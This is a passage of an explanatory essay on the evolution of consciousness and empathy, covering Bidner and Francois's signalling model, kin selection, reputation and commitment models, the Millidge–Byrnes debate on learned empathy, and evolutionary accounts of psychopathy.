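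| 5 | 3.00 | 100% | 4.0 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 3.25 | 100% | 4.0 | 0.7 | 2.3 |

Evolution stops at level 5. Everyone at that level already has a cooperative partner, so a sixth level would bring no benefit and would lower the net gain. If each further level subtracted 0.6 from the gain instead of 0.1, the net gain at level 2 would be 0.7, less than the 0.8 at level 1, and evolution would stop at level 1.

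### When consciousness evolves, and how far

Bidner and Francois prove that consciousness can evolve beyond level 1 only if a defector gains more from having a cooperative partner than a cooperator does. In the example, a defector gains 6 (7 instead of 1) and a cooperator gains 4. Fakers therefore do best when cooperators are common, which stops cooperators from taking over completely at the lower levels.

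Suppose instead that defecting on a cooperator yielded only 4.5 and that faking reduced the payoff by 0.8. Cooperators would then do better than fakers when they made up more than 40% of the population and worse below that share, so one type would die out. A richer inner life could then no longer improve anyone's choice of partner, because there would be either no defectors to avoid or no cooperators to find.

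The disadvantage of faking must also be neither too small nor too large. With the original payoffs, faking at level 1 has to lower a defector's payoff by between 1.6 and 3. Below 1.6, there are too few cooperators for the benefit of consciousness to outweigh its biological burden, and below 1.5 there are none. At 3 or above, defectors die out at level 1, and richer experience has no further use.

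The level of consciousness has a limit even if experience doesn't reduce fitness, because faking eventually reduces defectors' fitness enough to eliminate them. In the example, this happens at level 5. But Bidner and Francois show that, with suitable fitness penalties, the model can produce any level of consciousness. The richness of human experience therefore doesn't test the model, which would fit almost any amount of richness.

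Evolution can also get stuck at the start. If the biological cost at level 1 were 1.1 instead of 0.2, agents at that level would be 0.1 worse off than unconscious ones. Consciousness would never evolve, even though agents at level 5 would be 1.5 better off.

The model compares levels only after the mix of cooperators and defectors at each has settled, so it misses an early advantage for less conscious agents. If a few cooperators in the level 5 population drop to level 4 and pair with each other, they get 4 − 0.5 = 3.5 while everyone else gets 3.4, because there are no defectors among them. They spread until defectors appear who can imitate them for 2.75. Once these defectors make up an eighth of the group, its members get only 3.0. Slightly less conscious agents could therefore outcompete the others for a while, depending on how soon such defectors appeared.

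### Whether the code has to be felt

Bidner and Francois criticise other theories for describing a useful function without explaining why it has to be felt, but their own theory has the same problem. In the mathematics, *q* is just the number of labels an agent can attach to its brain states, and the results would be the same if the labels were not experiences. An unconscious agent whose labels took as many resources to maintain, and were as hard to copy, would be exactly as fit.

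Such an agent could be a cooperative robot that stores a number for how strongly it avoids each of 10,000 situations, such as 83 for breaking a promise to a stranger and 79 for watching another robot break one. It could answer questions about itself by looking up these numbers, without needing to feel anything. A robot built to defect, which also wouldn't need to feel anything, would have different numbers and would have to learn the cooperator's numbers before it could pass as a cooperator.

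An example from Bidner and Francois supports the same conclusion. They imagine a cooperator who sees red when someone cheats him or a stranger, and a defector who sees red only when he is the victim. Cooperators can recognise each other by this pattern without knowing whether red looks the same to both of them. Bidner and Francois use this to explain why evolution never gave people a way to convey exactly what an experience is like. But if only the pattern matters, cooperators could recognise each other just as well even if seeing red felt like nothing.

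Bidner and Francois also argue that a system for matching cooperators would have to be private and to differ between cooperators and defectors. It would probably deal with one thing at a time, because people can only describe one thing at a time, and it would help if it also covered imagined situations. Human consciousness fits this description, but so could the robot's numbers. They concede that they have not proved consciousness is necessary, only that something much like it would evolve under the right conditions.

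They could reply that feelings take fewer resources than any other private code available to animals. That may be true, particularly if animals already had feelings for some other reason, but nobody has compared the resources needed for a felt code with those needed for an unfelt one. And if feelings came first, helping cooperators find each other would be a later use for consciousness and would not explain its origin.

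Most experiences also reveal nothing about whether someone can be trusted. The taste of coffee is presumably much the same for honest people and cheats. Bidner and Francois answer that people need experiences in common to be sure they are discussing the same situation. But they may need only information in common. TN, for example, can tell people what is in front of him while saying he has no visual sensations.

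The model also does not explain why harmful things feel bad. Even if burns felt pleasant to everyone, cooperators could still recognise each other as long as their descriptions differed from defectors' descriptions. The match between feeling and benefit that impressed James would need another explanation.

The psychologist Mazor (2025), in *Mind-body dualism as social signalling*, suggests how talk about inner lives could win trust without the feelings themselves having any effect. People who believe that pain is more than a physical process seem more likely to care when others suffer, so they make attractive friends and partners. People therefore benefit from expressing this belief, and the most convincing way to do so is to hold it sincerely. The belief could spread whether or not it was true. Mazor explains why people think experience can't be physical, not why they have experiences, so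 he doesn't show that consciousness is useless. Interalia Magazine's *A social evolutionary purpose for consciousness* goes further and proposes that awareness only accompanies the brain activity that people communicate to each other, and has no effects of its own.

### Whether faking is hard enough

The model also requires that defectors find it burdensome to describe feelings they don't have. There is some evidence that honest and dishonest people differ in their brain activity and emotions. In 2013 Thomas Baumgartner and colleagues found that resting activity in the anterior insula, a brain area involved in emotion, predicted how readily people deceived others. How prone people said they were to negative emotions was also related to whether they cheated. Other experiments that Bidner and Francois cite suggest that misrepresenting one's emotions is unpleasant and puts the body under strain.

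These burdens seem small compared with the one in the example, where faking at level 1 uses up half of what two cooperators each gain by working together. In three experiments with more than 2,200 people, the Czech research group LEVYNA found that sacrifices signalling commitment to a group separated cooperators from selfish people more clearly under time pressure. But talking about one's feelings is usually much less of a burden than making a sacrifice.

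Cooperators also make faking easier every time they describe their inner lives, because defectors can learn what to say. Novels and memoirs contain detailed accounts of guilt that anyone can copy, and a chatbot can now write one in seconds, whether or not it feels anything. Self-deception, which Mazor thinks explains much of what people believe about their own minds, could make faking easier still. A defector who sincerely thought himself kind would avoid the strain of lying, though he would still have to get the details right.

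### Which animals would be conscious

Bidner and Francois conclude that consciousness is absent from any species that doesn't cooperate outside the family. This would rule out most insects. It also seems to rule out many solitary mammals, unless they inherited consciousness from more sociable ancestors. A polar bear has much the same brain structures as a wolf, so it would be surprising if only the wolf felt pain.

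Their essay gives amoebae as an example of creatures that undertake no social cooperation, but some do. When food runs out, cells of the amoeba *Dictyostelium* gather together, and some die forming a stalk that helps the others disperse as spores. *The Social Origins of Consciousness* (Andrews and Miller, 2025) cites this as altruism. The example shows that living things can make sacrifices for each other without, presumably, having any inner life to describe. It doesn't refute the model, because Bidner and Francois accept that cooperation can survive in other ways.

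Andrews and Miller propose a social theory that applies to far more animals. They suggest that feelings first became useful about 530 million years ago, when animals began to move faster and less predictably, which made it harder to stay together. An animal that felt bad when it lost its companions would watch them more closely and keep up with them. This needs no language and no idea of a self, which they think came later, so they reverse Humphrey's order. As evidence, they cite experiments in which animals of many species chose bodily pain over social pain. Company clearly matters a great deal to these animals, but an unfelt urge to stay close could produce the same choices.

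### When agents can see who will cooperate

In Bidner and Francois's model, consciousness is useful only because agents can't see who is a cooperator. If they could, cooperators would pair with each other and get 4, while defectors would be left with other defectors and get 1. In the example, the biological burden of consciousness at level 5 would reduce a cooperator's 4 to 3.4, while an unconscious cooperator would keep the full 4. Competition would then remove consciousness and leave cooperation in place.

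Bidner and Francois use this reasoning to explain why experience is private. If people could observe each other's experience directly, they would know who was a cooperator, and nobody would gain by describing their own. Bostrom raises a similar possibility, that agents in the far future could audit each other instead of relying on displays that use up resources.

The argument is clearest when agents can see each other's characters perfectly. People can see a blush or hear a voice shake, but they often misjudge each other. Descriptions of inner lives could still help when people are unsure of each other's characters, so partial visibility might reduce the advantage of consciousness without removing it.

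Unconscious agents might not need to see each other's characters to cooperate. If they could sustain full cooperation by monitoring and punishing cheats, and this reduced each agent's payoff by less than 0.6, they would do better than the conscious agents at level 5. Bidner and Francois leave monitoring and punishment out of the model, so its unconscious agents never get a payoff above 1.

That threshold of 0.6 is the biological cost assumed for level 5. Bidner and Francois cite estimates of the real cost that compare the energy use of conscious and unconscious brains, so the estimates include everything else that differs between the two. If experience itself has no biological cost, agents that could see each other's characters would gain nothing by losing consciousness. Selection would not remove it even though it was no longer useful, but it could still disappear by chance.

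## Why empathy could evolve

Bidner and Francois assume in their model that some agents are cooperators. They don't explain why any animal would evolve to care what happens to another, when helping takes time and food and is sometimes dangerous. Biologists and economists have proposed several ways in which caring could still raise fitness. These support different kinds of empathy, and some would work even if the animal felt nothing.

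### Care of young and relatives

A mammal that ignores her newborn's cries may lose it, so selection favours parents who notice distress and act on it. Many researchers, including Jean Decety and colleagues (cited in *Caring animals and care ethics*), think empathy began this way. *Altruistic responses to the most vulnerable involve sensorimotor processes* suggests that primates later extended the response from their own young to members of their group. The hormone oxytocin helps prepare mammals to care for their young. According to *Oxytocin and the Neurobiology of Prosocial Behavior*, a nasal dose increases human adults' preference for infant faces and makes women more responsive to crying.

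The biologist William Hamilton showed in 1964 how the same reasoning applies to other relatives. A gene for helping spreads if

*rb* > *c*,

where *c* is the fitness the helper loses, *b* is the fitness the recipient gains, and *r* is how closely the two are related. For full siblings *r* is 1/2, and for first cousins it is 1/8. An animal that gives up one offspring so that its sister can raise three more comes out ahead, because half of three is more than one. Doing the same for a cousin would be a loss.

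Gorrell, McAdam and colleagues (2010), in *Adopting kin enhances inclusive fitness in asocial red squirrels*, applied this rule to red squirrels, which live alone and chase intruders away. Among 2,230 litters over 19 years in the Yukon, they found five females that had adopted an orphan, each related to the one she adopted. Another 29 litters lost their mother while a nursing female lived nearby, but none was adopted. Only two of them had a nursing relative nearby.

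One of the adopting females already had four young. The researchers' figures imply that the orphan had about a 21% chance of surviving until spring in a litter of five. Its relatedness to her was 0.368, so *rb* was about 0.078. Its arrival lowered each of her own young's chances of survival by about 3.5 percentage points, or 0.14 of a survivor in total. Gorrell and colleagues halve this because a mother shares half her genes with her young, which makes *c* about 0.070. *rb* was therefore slightly greater than *c*, so she gained by adopting the orphan, but adopting a second would have left her worse off.

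The other four cases are less impressive. Two of the females had just lost their own litters, so by this measure they lost nothing when they adopted, and the other two gained an estimated 0.0002 each. *Can Hamilton's rule be violated?* also warns that field estimates like these are not strict tests of the rule.

Hatchwell, Gullett and Adams (2014), in *Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits*, studied birds that feed other pairs' chicks after their own nests fail. Helpers are less likely to survive, but each adds about 0.29 young males to the next year's breeding population. Although helpers' average relatedness to the chicks is only 0.16, the benefits to relatives outweigh the helpers' lower chance of survival. Many helpers nevertheless feed unrelated chicks. They recognise relatives by calls they learned when young, and relying on such cues will sometimes lead to mistakes.

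Kin selection therefore favours empathic concern in the form of an urge to help, triggered by certain cues. Affective empathy could provide this urge if a mother finds her baby's distress so unpleasant that she tries to end it. But the urge need not involve feeling. *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* reports that the rule accurately predicted when altruism would evolve in robots, which presumably felt nothing for each other.

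### Returned favours and good names

Evolution can also favour helping between unrelated animals if they meet again. Suppose that helping lowers the giver's fitness by 1 unit and raises the receiver's by 5, and that each partner stops helping once the other cheats. An animal then does better by continuing to cooperate than by cheating if the chance of another meeting is above 1 in 5. The biologist Robert Trivers, who proposed this explanation in 1971, thought that sympathy evolved to direct help to those in the greatest need. They gain the most from a given amount of help and so have the most reason to return it. This kind of selection favours empathic concern and enough cognitive empathy to judge who needs help and who is pretending.

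A helper may also benefit from being known as someone who cares. Steven Byrnes argues in *Social drives 1* (2025) that people learn from everyday life to value friends who are upset by their troubles, because such friends want to help. However, an observer who sees someone refuse to help has to decide whether the refusal was selfish or justified.

### Judging people from their own point of view

*Evolution of empathetic moral evaluation* (Radzvilavicius, Stewart and Plotkin, 2019) models this problem. Players meet in pairs, and one of them, the donor, can give up some of their own payoff to give the other a larger benefit. Some players always help, some never do, and discriminators help only people they consider good. An observer then labels the donor good or bad according to a social norm that everyone shares.

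The model compares four norms. Under all of them, helping a good person counts as good and refusing to help one counts as bad, but they differ on how to treat a bad person.

| Norm | Helping a bad person is | Refusing a bad person is | Effect of more perspective-taking on cooperation | Does perspective-taking evolve upward? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern Judging | Bad | Good | Large increase | Yes, to a high level, if it starts above a threshold |
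| Simple Standing | Good | Good | Increase | At first, but it later falls to zero |
| Scoring | Good | Bad | None | No, because it makes no difference |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad | Increase, but cooperation stays lower than under the other norms | Yes, to the maximum, if it starts above a threshold |

Players see different events and make mistakes, so they disagree about who is good. Suppose Anna refuses to help Ben because she thinks he is a cheat, but Carla, who is watching, thinks he is honest. With probability *E*, Carla judges Anna by Anna's opinion of Ben and, under Stern Judging, approves of the refusal. Otherwise she uses her own opinion and condemns Anna.

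Suppose everyone is a discriminator who follows Stern Judging, 2% of attempts to help fail, and observers assign the wrong label 2% of the time. According to the equations, the average player then looks good to 96% of the others if *E* is 1, 83% if *E* is 0.5, and 50% if *E* is 0. When *E* is 0, labels are no more accurate than chance, and someone who never helps also looks good to half the population. Such a player receives as much help as anyone else but gives up nothing to help others, so players who never help take over.

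Radzvilavicius and colleagues also simulated populations of 100 players who tended to copy the strategies of those who did better. Average cooperation ranged from almost none to almost complete, depending on *E*. Stern Judging produced the most cooperation when *E* was high, as earlier studies had found. When *E* was close to zero, Scoring did best, because it ignores the recipient's reputation and so gives players less to disagree about.

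Those earlier studies assumed that everyone agreed about reputations, which is mathematically equivalent to setting *E* to 1. A trusted court or an accurate public record could therefore have the same effect as perspective-taking.

To find out whether *E* would evolve, Radzvilavicius and colleagues let it vary between players in a population of discriminators. Under Stern Judging, if help is worth five times its cost and errors are again 2%, their formula gives two critical values of *E*, about 0.27 and 0.73. If *E* starts below 0.27, it falls to zero, and cooperation then collapses. If it starts above 0.27, it moves towards 0.73 and stays there. If help is worth less than about 3.4 times its cost, no high value of *E* is stable.

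Carla both loses and gains by taking other people's perspectives. She thinks well of more people if she accepts their reasons, so she gives up something to help more of them. In return, observers who also think well of those people approve of her for helping. But if nearly everyone already judges Carla by her own opinions, she gains little by sharing theirs, which is why *E* stops short of 1.

Under Shunning, there is a single threshold for *E*, about 0.19 with the same numbers. *E* rises to 1 in populations above it and falls to 0 in those below it, where only defectors remain. Under Simple Standing, *E* first settles at an intermediate value, but players who always help then spread among the discriminators. This lowers the value of *E* that selection favours, and the process repeats until *E* reaches zero and defectors can invade.

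So evolution can raise *E* and keep it high under two of the four norms, but only if *E* is already fairly common. The model doesn't explain how it would first become common. Observers in the model can also read a donor's opinions without effort or error. In real life, a selfish person can always claim to have thought the other person was a cheat, and observers who accept every such excuse will reward selfishness.

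Only one part of cognitive empathy evolves in this model. *E* is only the probability of using another person's opinion and involves no shared feeling. A program could do the same by looking up what the donor believed.

### Emotions that keep promises

The economist Robert Frank gave feelings a more direct role in *Passions within Reason* (1988). He considered cases where people would benefit from making a promise but would later benefit from breaking it. Suppose a cook and a manager want to open a restaurant together. The cook could take kickbacks from suppliers and the manager could alter the accounts, probably without getting caught. If both care only about money, each can foresee that the other will cheat, so they never open the restaurant.

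If each of them would feel bad enough about cheating the other to outweigh the money, they can open it and both do well. The emotion is a disadvantage whenever they have a chance to cheat, but it also makes others willing to be their partners. This works only if other people can recognise the emotion in advance. Frank thought they often can, because blushes, expressions and tones of voice are hard to control. In experiments he ran with Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan, strangers who had talked for half an hour predicted better than chance who would cheat them in a prisoner's dilemma.

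Honest people would probably not replace cheats entirely. Suppose two cooperators get 4 each, two defectors get 2 each, and a defector paired with a cooperator gets 6 and leaves the cooperator with nothing. A cooperator can give up 1 to check a partner's character, which guarantees her a net payoff of 3. Without checking, she gets an average of 4 multiplied by the share of cooperators in the population, so checking is worthwhile only when that share is below 75%. When the share is higher, cooperators stop checking and defectors spread until checking is worthwhile again. Defectors can then pair only with each other, and they decline. This frequency-dependent selection keeps both types in the population.

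Frank's argument supports the evolution of affective empathy, empathic concern and guilt, because these make cheating unpleasant for the cheater. Cognitive empathy helps people judge a possible partner, but a partner's cognitive empathy is no reassurance, because con artists have it too. The emotions Frank describes change what people do, unlike the experiences in Bidner and Francois's model.

Emotions unrelated to empathy can make a commitment credible too. Frank gives the example of a man whose briefcase is worth less than the wages he would lose by going to court over it. A thief will steal it if he knows the owner would weigh the lost wages against its value, but may not if he knows the owner loses his temper. An enforceable contract can also make a promise credible, but only when someone can prove a breach.

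### When like meets like

Caring can spread even if nobody can tell who cares, as long as caring people meet each other more often than by chance. This may happen because relatives live close together, or because neighbours learn their values from the same people. *The inclusive fitness controversy* points out that Hamilton's rule covers such cases, since *r* can be above zero for reasons other than kinship.

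In *Homo Moralis* (2013), the economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull worked out which preferences would survive under these conditions. They consider people who give some weight to their own payoff and some to the payoff they would get if everyone acted as they did. The second weight, *κ*, is their degree of morality. A person with a *κ* of 0 is selfish, and a person with a *κ* of 1 does only what she would want everyone to do. Assortment, *σ*, measures how much more likely a person with rare preferences is to meet someone who shares them than she would be if meetings were random.

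The helping game shows how the two are related. Help costs *c* and is worth *b*. Whatever her partner does, helping lowers a person's own payoff by *c*, and this counts with a weight of 1 − *κ*. If everyone helped, she would get *b* − *c* instead of nothing, which counts with a weight of *κ*. She therefore helps if

*κ*(*b* − *c*) > (1 − *κ*)*c*,

which simplifies to *κb* > *c*. A rare helper among people who don't help pays *c* every time, and with probability *σ* she meets another helper and gets *b*. Helping therefore raises her fitness if *σb* > *c*, which is Hamilton's rule with *σ* in place of *r*.

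If *κ* equals *σ*, she helps exactly when she gains by helping. Suppose both are 0.25 and *b* is 5. She helps if she has to give up 1, since 1.25 is more than 1, but not if she has to give up 2. A selfish person would miss a gain in the first case, and someone with a *κ* of 0.5 would lose by helping in the second. Alger and Weibull prove that, under fairly general conditions, preferences with *κ* equal to *σ* are stable in many kinds of interaction, while preferences that lead to different behaviour are not. Selfishness is generally stable only if there is no assortment.

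This result supports the evolution of morality, but only partly supports the evolution of empathy. A person who asks what would happen if everyone did the same is applying a principle, which doesn't require her to know or care how anyone feels. In the helping game, someone who gave a weight of 0.25 to her partner's welfare would behave the same way, so assortment could support empathic concern there. In other situations the two kinds of preference lead to different choices, and the result favours the principle. It provides no particular support for affective or cognitive empathy.

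### Whether empathy needs selection

All these explanations assume that empathy exists because it was useful. In *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (Millidge, 2023), the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that the basic ability is a by-product of how mammals and birds learn. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A brain learns a detailed model of the world, but its built-in rewards and punishments, such as sweetness and pain, are few and simple.
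2. An animal can't try out every possible situation, so it has to learn to estimate how good or bad a new one will be from its resemblance to earlier ones.
3. An efficient brain uses many of the same concepts for itself and for others. Separate concepts for "I am hurt" and "she is hurt" would require more storage and more experience to learn.
4. The two situations therefore look alike to the part of the brain that estimates rewards, and another animal's pain registers as bad.

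If Millidge is right, animals should empathise more with those who resemble them, and empathy should be common among mammals and birds. Both seem to be true. Rats that watch another rat receive painful shocks become more sensitive to pain, and they will give up food if pulling the lever for it shocks another rat. Millidge thinks selection then adjusted empathy, often by reducing it.

In *Against empathy-by-default*, Byrnes (2024) replies that the brain would soon correct such a mistake. Tofu and feta look alike, but people who have eaten both don't like one because they like the other. Likewise, a baby who enjoys hugs might at first enjoy watching someone else get one. But the pleasant touch never arrives, so the baby's brain should learn to stop expecting it. Suppose the brain initially predicts half the usual pleasure and corrects 10% of its error each time. After the baby has watched 20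 hugs, the prediction falls to about 6% of the usual pleasure. Adults still wince at other people's injuries, so Byrnes concludes that an evolved mechanism must keep the response going.

When a commenter raised this objection under his essay, Millidge answered that people do become less sensitive to things they see often. Where empathy lasts, he suggested, the brain may turn the mistaken signal into a real reward or punishment, depending on whether the other person is a friend or an enemy. He comes close to conceding the point, because such a mechanism would probably have had to evolve. Alternatively, learning might keep empathy going because being kind usually brings benefits in return. Byrnes doubts this is enough, since people who are kind only for what they get would stop as soon as kindness no longer benefited them.

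Byrnes has proposed that the thought of a friend in pain could trigger an inborn response. Fear may work in a similar way. A person who closes her eyes in a room with a large spider stays frightened, he thinks, because the thought of the spider repeatedly triggers the brain's inborn alarm, which prevents her from learning that unseen spiders are harmless. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026) sketches how brain circuits might produce such a response to a friend's pain, but the proposal is largely hypothetical.

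The distribution of empathy among animals doesn't settle the dispute. Mammals and birds learn in the way Millidge describes, but most of them also care for their young, so selection for parental care would produce much the same pattern. Fish might help separate the two explanations. *Emotions spread like contagious diseases* concludes from studies of zebrafish, which abandon their eggs, that emotional contagion is ancient and partly genetic. This suggests that contagion doesn't depend on parental care, but selection may have favoured it directly, because sharing a neighbour's fear is useful when a predator is near. *Physiological state matching in a pair bonded poison frog* notes that evidence from animals other than mammals and birds is still scarce.

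Byrnes and Millidge agree about cognitive empathy. An animal that has to predict what others will do benefits greatly from modelling their minds, and no correction removes that ability, because the predictions are accurate. They disagree about empathic concern. If Byrnes is right, a mutation could disable the mechanism behind it and leave intelligence intact, so concern would last only where it is advantageous. If Millidge is right, concern would be harder to remove through competition, at least in animals that learn as mammals do.

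### What empathy costs

Someone who cares about others can be exploited. Byrnes points out that if you care how I feel, I can influence you by being miserable, or by pretending to be. *Goal-directed, habitual and Pavlovian prosocial behavior* reviews experiments by the psychologist Daniel Batson and colleagues in which people who felt empathy for a partner in a prisoner's dilemma kept cooperating even after learning that the partner had defected. Trivers's explanation depends on withdrawing help from cheats, which strong empathic concern can make harder.

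Affective empathy also makes others' suffering unpleasant, and helping them isn't the only way to end the discomfort. A commuter who sees a man slumped on a bench may feel better if she stops to help and misses her train, but she may also feel better if she looks at her phone instead. Byrnes therefore thinks the real puzzle is why people ever keep paying attention to suffering. He suggests that they want others to admire them for it, that anxiety makes it hard to look away, and that they love some of the people who are suffering. An animal with affective empathy but no empathic concern could feel the distress without gaining the friends it might have made by helping.

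Empathy is also partial. In other experiments by Batson's group, people who felt empathy for one person favoured that person over others in greater need. They also gave that person more money when this left their group worse off and damaged their own reputations. In the model of Radzvilavicius and colleagues, people who lose their good reputation also lose other people's help.

However, some partiality raises fitness. *Creating a Compassionate World* argues that because caring uses resources, evolution has restricted it mostly to those closest to us. A ewe usually refuses to feed an orphaned lamb, and Hamilton's rule explains why a ewe that accepted every lamb would leave fewer descendants.

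People and other animals also feel less empathy for rivals, and sometimes enjoy their misfortunes. Byrnes attributes this to an inborn setting in the brain that marks others as friends or enemies and can reverse the response to their pain. Experience must help determine who counts as an enemy, since genes can't specify that in advance. Millidge describes a brain-imaging study of Israeli Jewish and Palestinian Arab adolescents. Their brains at first responded to the pain of both groups, but the response then weakened for the other group and grew for their own.

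The forum essay *Why Does Empathy Have an Off-Switch?* compares the ability to switch off empathy to tit for tat, the strategy of cooperating until the other side defects. Suppose helping lowers an animal's fitness by 1, friends later return help worth 3, and rivals return nothing. If the animal meets friends and rivals equally often, it gains an average of 0.5 per meeting by helping everyone and 1 by helping only friends. Since fitness is relative, helping a rival can also harm the helper by strengthening a competitor. Selection would therefore tend to favour animals that can suppress their empathy over those that always feel it and those that never do. The same ability makes it easier for otherwise kind people to take part in atrocities. Millidge notes that mass killings usually follow a long period in which the killers learn to see their victims as less than human.

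## Whether people with less empathy do better

If empathy is a handicap, people who feel much less of it than most should have more descendants, earn more or rise higher than everyone else. We can't compare a society without empathy to one that has it, so the nearest available test is to compare people within a society, though this tests only the effects of empathy, not those of consciousness.

### Psychopathy and how common it is

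Much of the research concerns psychopathy, a personality disorder marked by shallow emotions, a lack of empathy or remorse, deceit, impulsiveness and persistent antisocial behaviour. Clinicians usually assess it with the Psychopathy Checklist–Revised, which the psychologist Robert Hare published in 1991. They interview the person, read the case records and score 20 items, for a total between 0 and 40. The usual threshold for a diagnosis is 30, though some countries use 25.

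*Is it good to be bad?*, a review of the evolutionary research by Ene, Wong and Salali (2022), describes four groups of traits on the checklist: interpersonal (such as superficial charm and lying), affective (such as callousness and lack of remorse), lifestyle (such as impulsiveness and irresponsibility) and antisocial (such as juvenile delinquency and poor control of behaviour). Only the affective group measures a lack of feeling for others, and its four items contribute at most 8 of the 40 points. Anyone who scores 30 must therefore have many of the other traits too, so if they do badly in life, low empathy may not be the reason.

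Psychopathic traits vary by degree, so estimates of how many people are psychopaths depend on the measure. *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues, 2021) combined 15 studies with a total of 11,497 adults and estimated that 4.5% of adults are psychopaths. Studies that used the checklist or its short version gave 1.2%, while those that used other measures, mostly questionnaires, gave 5.4%. The rate was 7.9% in men and 2.9% in women. Psychopathy is far more common in prison. Among North American prisoners, 15.7% of men and 10.3% of women reach the checklist's threshold.

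### An advantage that depends on being rare

On one evolutionary account, psychopathy is an adaptation for exploiting people who cooperate. Like the cheats in Frank's argument, psychopaths would do well while they were rare and worse as they became more common, so frequency-dependent selection would keep them a small minority.

Biologists illustrate this logic with the hawk-dove game. Two animals meet over a prize worth 2. Hawks fight for it and doves don't. When two hawks meet, one wins the prize and the other suffers an injury that costs 20, so on average each gets (2 − 20) ÷ 2 = −9. A hawk that meets a dove takes the whole prize and the dove gets nothing. Two doves share the prize and get 1 each. If *p* is the share of hawks in the population, the average payoffs are

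hawk: −9*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 − 11*p*

dove: 1 − *p*.

These are equal when *p* is 0.1.

| Share of hawks | Average payoff to a hawk | Average payoff to a dove | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.45 | 0.95 | Hawks become more common |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.90 | The shares stay the same |
| 20% | −0.20 | 0.80 | Hawks become rarer |

In general, when losing a fight does more harm than the prize is worth, the share of hawks settles at the value of the prize divided by the harm, here 2/20. Memorial University's *Evolutionary Game Theory* works through a version in which the harm is 10 and hawks settle at 20%. These numbers are illustrations, not estimates. Anyone could get close to the checklist's figure for psychopathy by setting the harm at 200, which gives 1% hawks. Doves also don't need empathy, since they may share the prize only because they are afraid of getting hurt.

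In *Antisocial personality disorder*, Colman and Wilson (1997) built a version of the game with many players to try to explain why the disorder, which overlaps with psychopathy, remains about equally common in very different societies despite growing efforts to reduce antisocial behaviour. But a result of 10% can mean either that one animal in ten is always a hawk or that every animal acts like a hawk a tenth of the time. The second reading fits a trait that varies by degree at least as well as the first does.

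In the hawk-dove game, hawks and doves do equally well once their shares of the population have settled. If psychopaths had as many children as other people, that would therefore be consistent either with frequency-dependent selection or with psychopathy making no difference to fitness.

Balbuena, Kolla and Logan (2026), in *Propensity to Punish in High Psychopathy may Promote Cooperation*, looked for the pattern by pairing 60 male students with high or low scores on a psychopathy questionnaire for 40 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma played for money. After adjusting for the players' moves and pairings, they found that high scorers earned about half a point more per round than low scorers, but lost about a point per round when both players were high scorers. High scorers therefore seem to have an advantage only when paired with low scorers. Without the adjustments, however, the two groups earned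 almost the same on average, 73.5 points for high scorers and 74 for low scorers.

The high scorers were also no more likely to defect unprovoked. They defected on the first move, or against a partner who had just cooperated, 42% of the time, compared with 45% for low scorers. The groups differed more clearly in retaliation. High scorers answered a defection with another 78% of the time, compared with 68% for low scorers.

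Balbuena and colleagues then simulated populations that used these probabilities. When 5% of the population started with tit for tat, that strategy replaced both kinds of student in all 50 runs. With a laxer version, which defected without provocation 15% of the time and did not retaliate against 15% of defections, high scorers took over in every run.

That result doesn't support the idea that psychopathy is an advantage only while it is rare. In the simulation, a high scorer got 81 points against a low scorer, compared with 80 for another low scorer. Against a high scorer, he got 75, compared with 74 for a low scorer. This tiny advantage lasted however common high scorers became, even though a population of high scorers got fewer points than a population of low scorers.

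### A response to a harsh childhood, or a disorder

Another explanation is that psychopathy is a response to harsh early conditions. Frequent stress in childhood could weaken the body's stress response, leaving a person less sensitive to danger and disapproval. Such a person would take more risks, seek more partners and invest less in each child. This might raise fitness where people often die young, because someone who waits for better conditions may die before having children.

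Ene and colleagues describe some evidence for this. Among male convicts, those with stronger affective traits had more children only if they grew up with parents who abused drugs or alcohol. In a study of 561 adoptive families, antisocial behaviour in the biological mother predicted callousness in children who had no contact with her, but warm encouragement from the adoptive mother reduced the risk. This shows that upbringing matters, but it doesn't show that callousness is a useful response to a bad one. In heritability studies, genes account for 40–60% of the variation in psychopathy, so childhood conditions can't be the whole explanation.

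Psychopathy could also be a disorder that new mutations keep in the population although selection works against it, in which case lacking empathy need never have been an advantage. Suppose that new mutations cause it in 1 of every 1,000 births, and that people who have it leave 10% fewer children. On the simplest assumptions about inheritance, it becomes more common until selection removes as many cases in each generation as mutation adds. This happens when about 1% of people have it, because 10% of 1% is 1 in 1,000.

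If psychopathy is a disorder, psychopaths might show other signs of disturbed development. Pullman, Refaie and colleagues (2021), in *Is Psychopathy a Mental Disorder or an Adaptation?*, looked at handedness, because people with conditions such as schizophrenia are more often left-handed or mixed-handed. Across 16 studies, they found no such difference between people high and low in psychopathy, whether in the community, among offenders or among psychiatric patients. This counts against psychopathy being a disorder of early brain development, but a mutation could still weaken empathy without affecting handedness.

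Supporters of the adaptive account also cite *Nepotistic Patterns of Violent Psychopathy* (2012), a study of violent male offenders. Men with higher psychopathy scores tended to be less closely related to their victims. Krupp, Sewall and colleagues (2013), in *Psychopathy, adaptation, and disorder*, interpret this as nepotism, which would make sense if selection had shaped psychopaths to spare people who share their genes. A simpler possibility is that the pattern reflects the kinds of crime psychopaths commit. Pullman and colleagues note that psychopaths commit more planned crimes for gain, such as robbery, than other offenders do, and robbers usually choose strangers.

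### Children, health and parental care

Many studies measure sexual behaviour instead of counting children. People with high psychopathy scores start having sex earlier, have more partners and prefer short relationships. Part of this association arises because the checklist clinicians use to measure psychopathy includes promiscuity and many short marriages among its items. Having more partners also doesn't necessarily lead to more children, particularly where people use contraception.

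Studies that count children have had conflicting results. In one community sample, both men and women with higher scores had fewer children, after adjustment for age. In a sample of people past the age of having children, those with higher scores had more. Ene and colleagues' review shows that the results also differ between the groups of traits.

| Traits | Number of children | Health |
|---|---|---|
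| Interpersonal | More among male convicts and in an older community sample, but fewer grandchildren in the latter | Less physical illness in the older community sample |
| Affective | Fewer among male convicts, except those whose parents abused drugs or alcohol; more in another older community sample | With interpersonal traits, no worse or somewhat better among male convicts |
| Lifestyle | Fewer among male convicts | More physical illness in the person's children |
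| Antisocial | Higher scores among women in regions with higher birth rates | With lifestyle traits, worse physical and mental health among male convicts |

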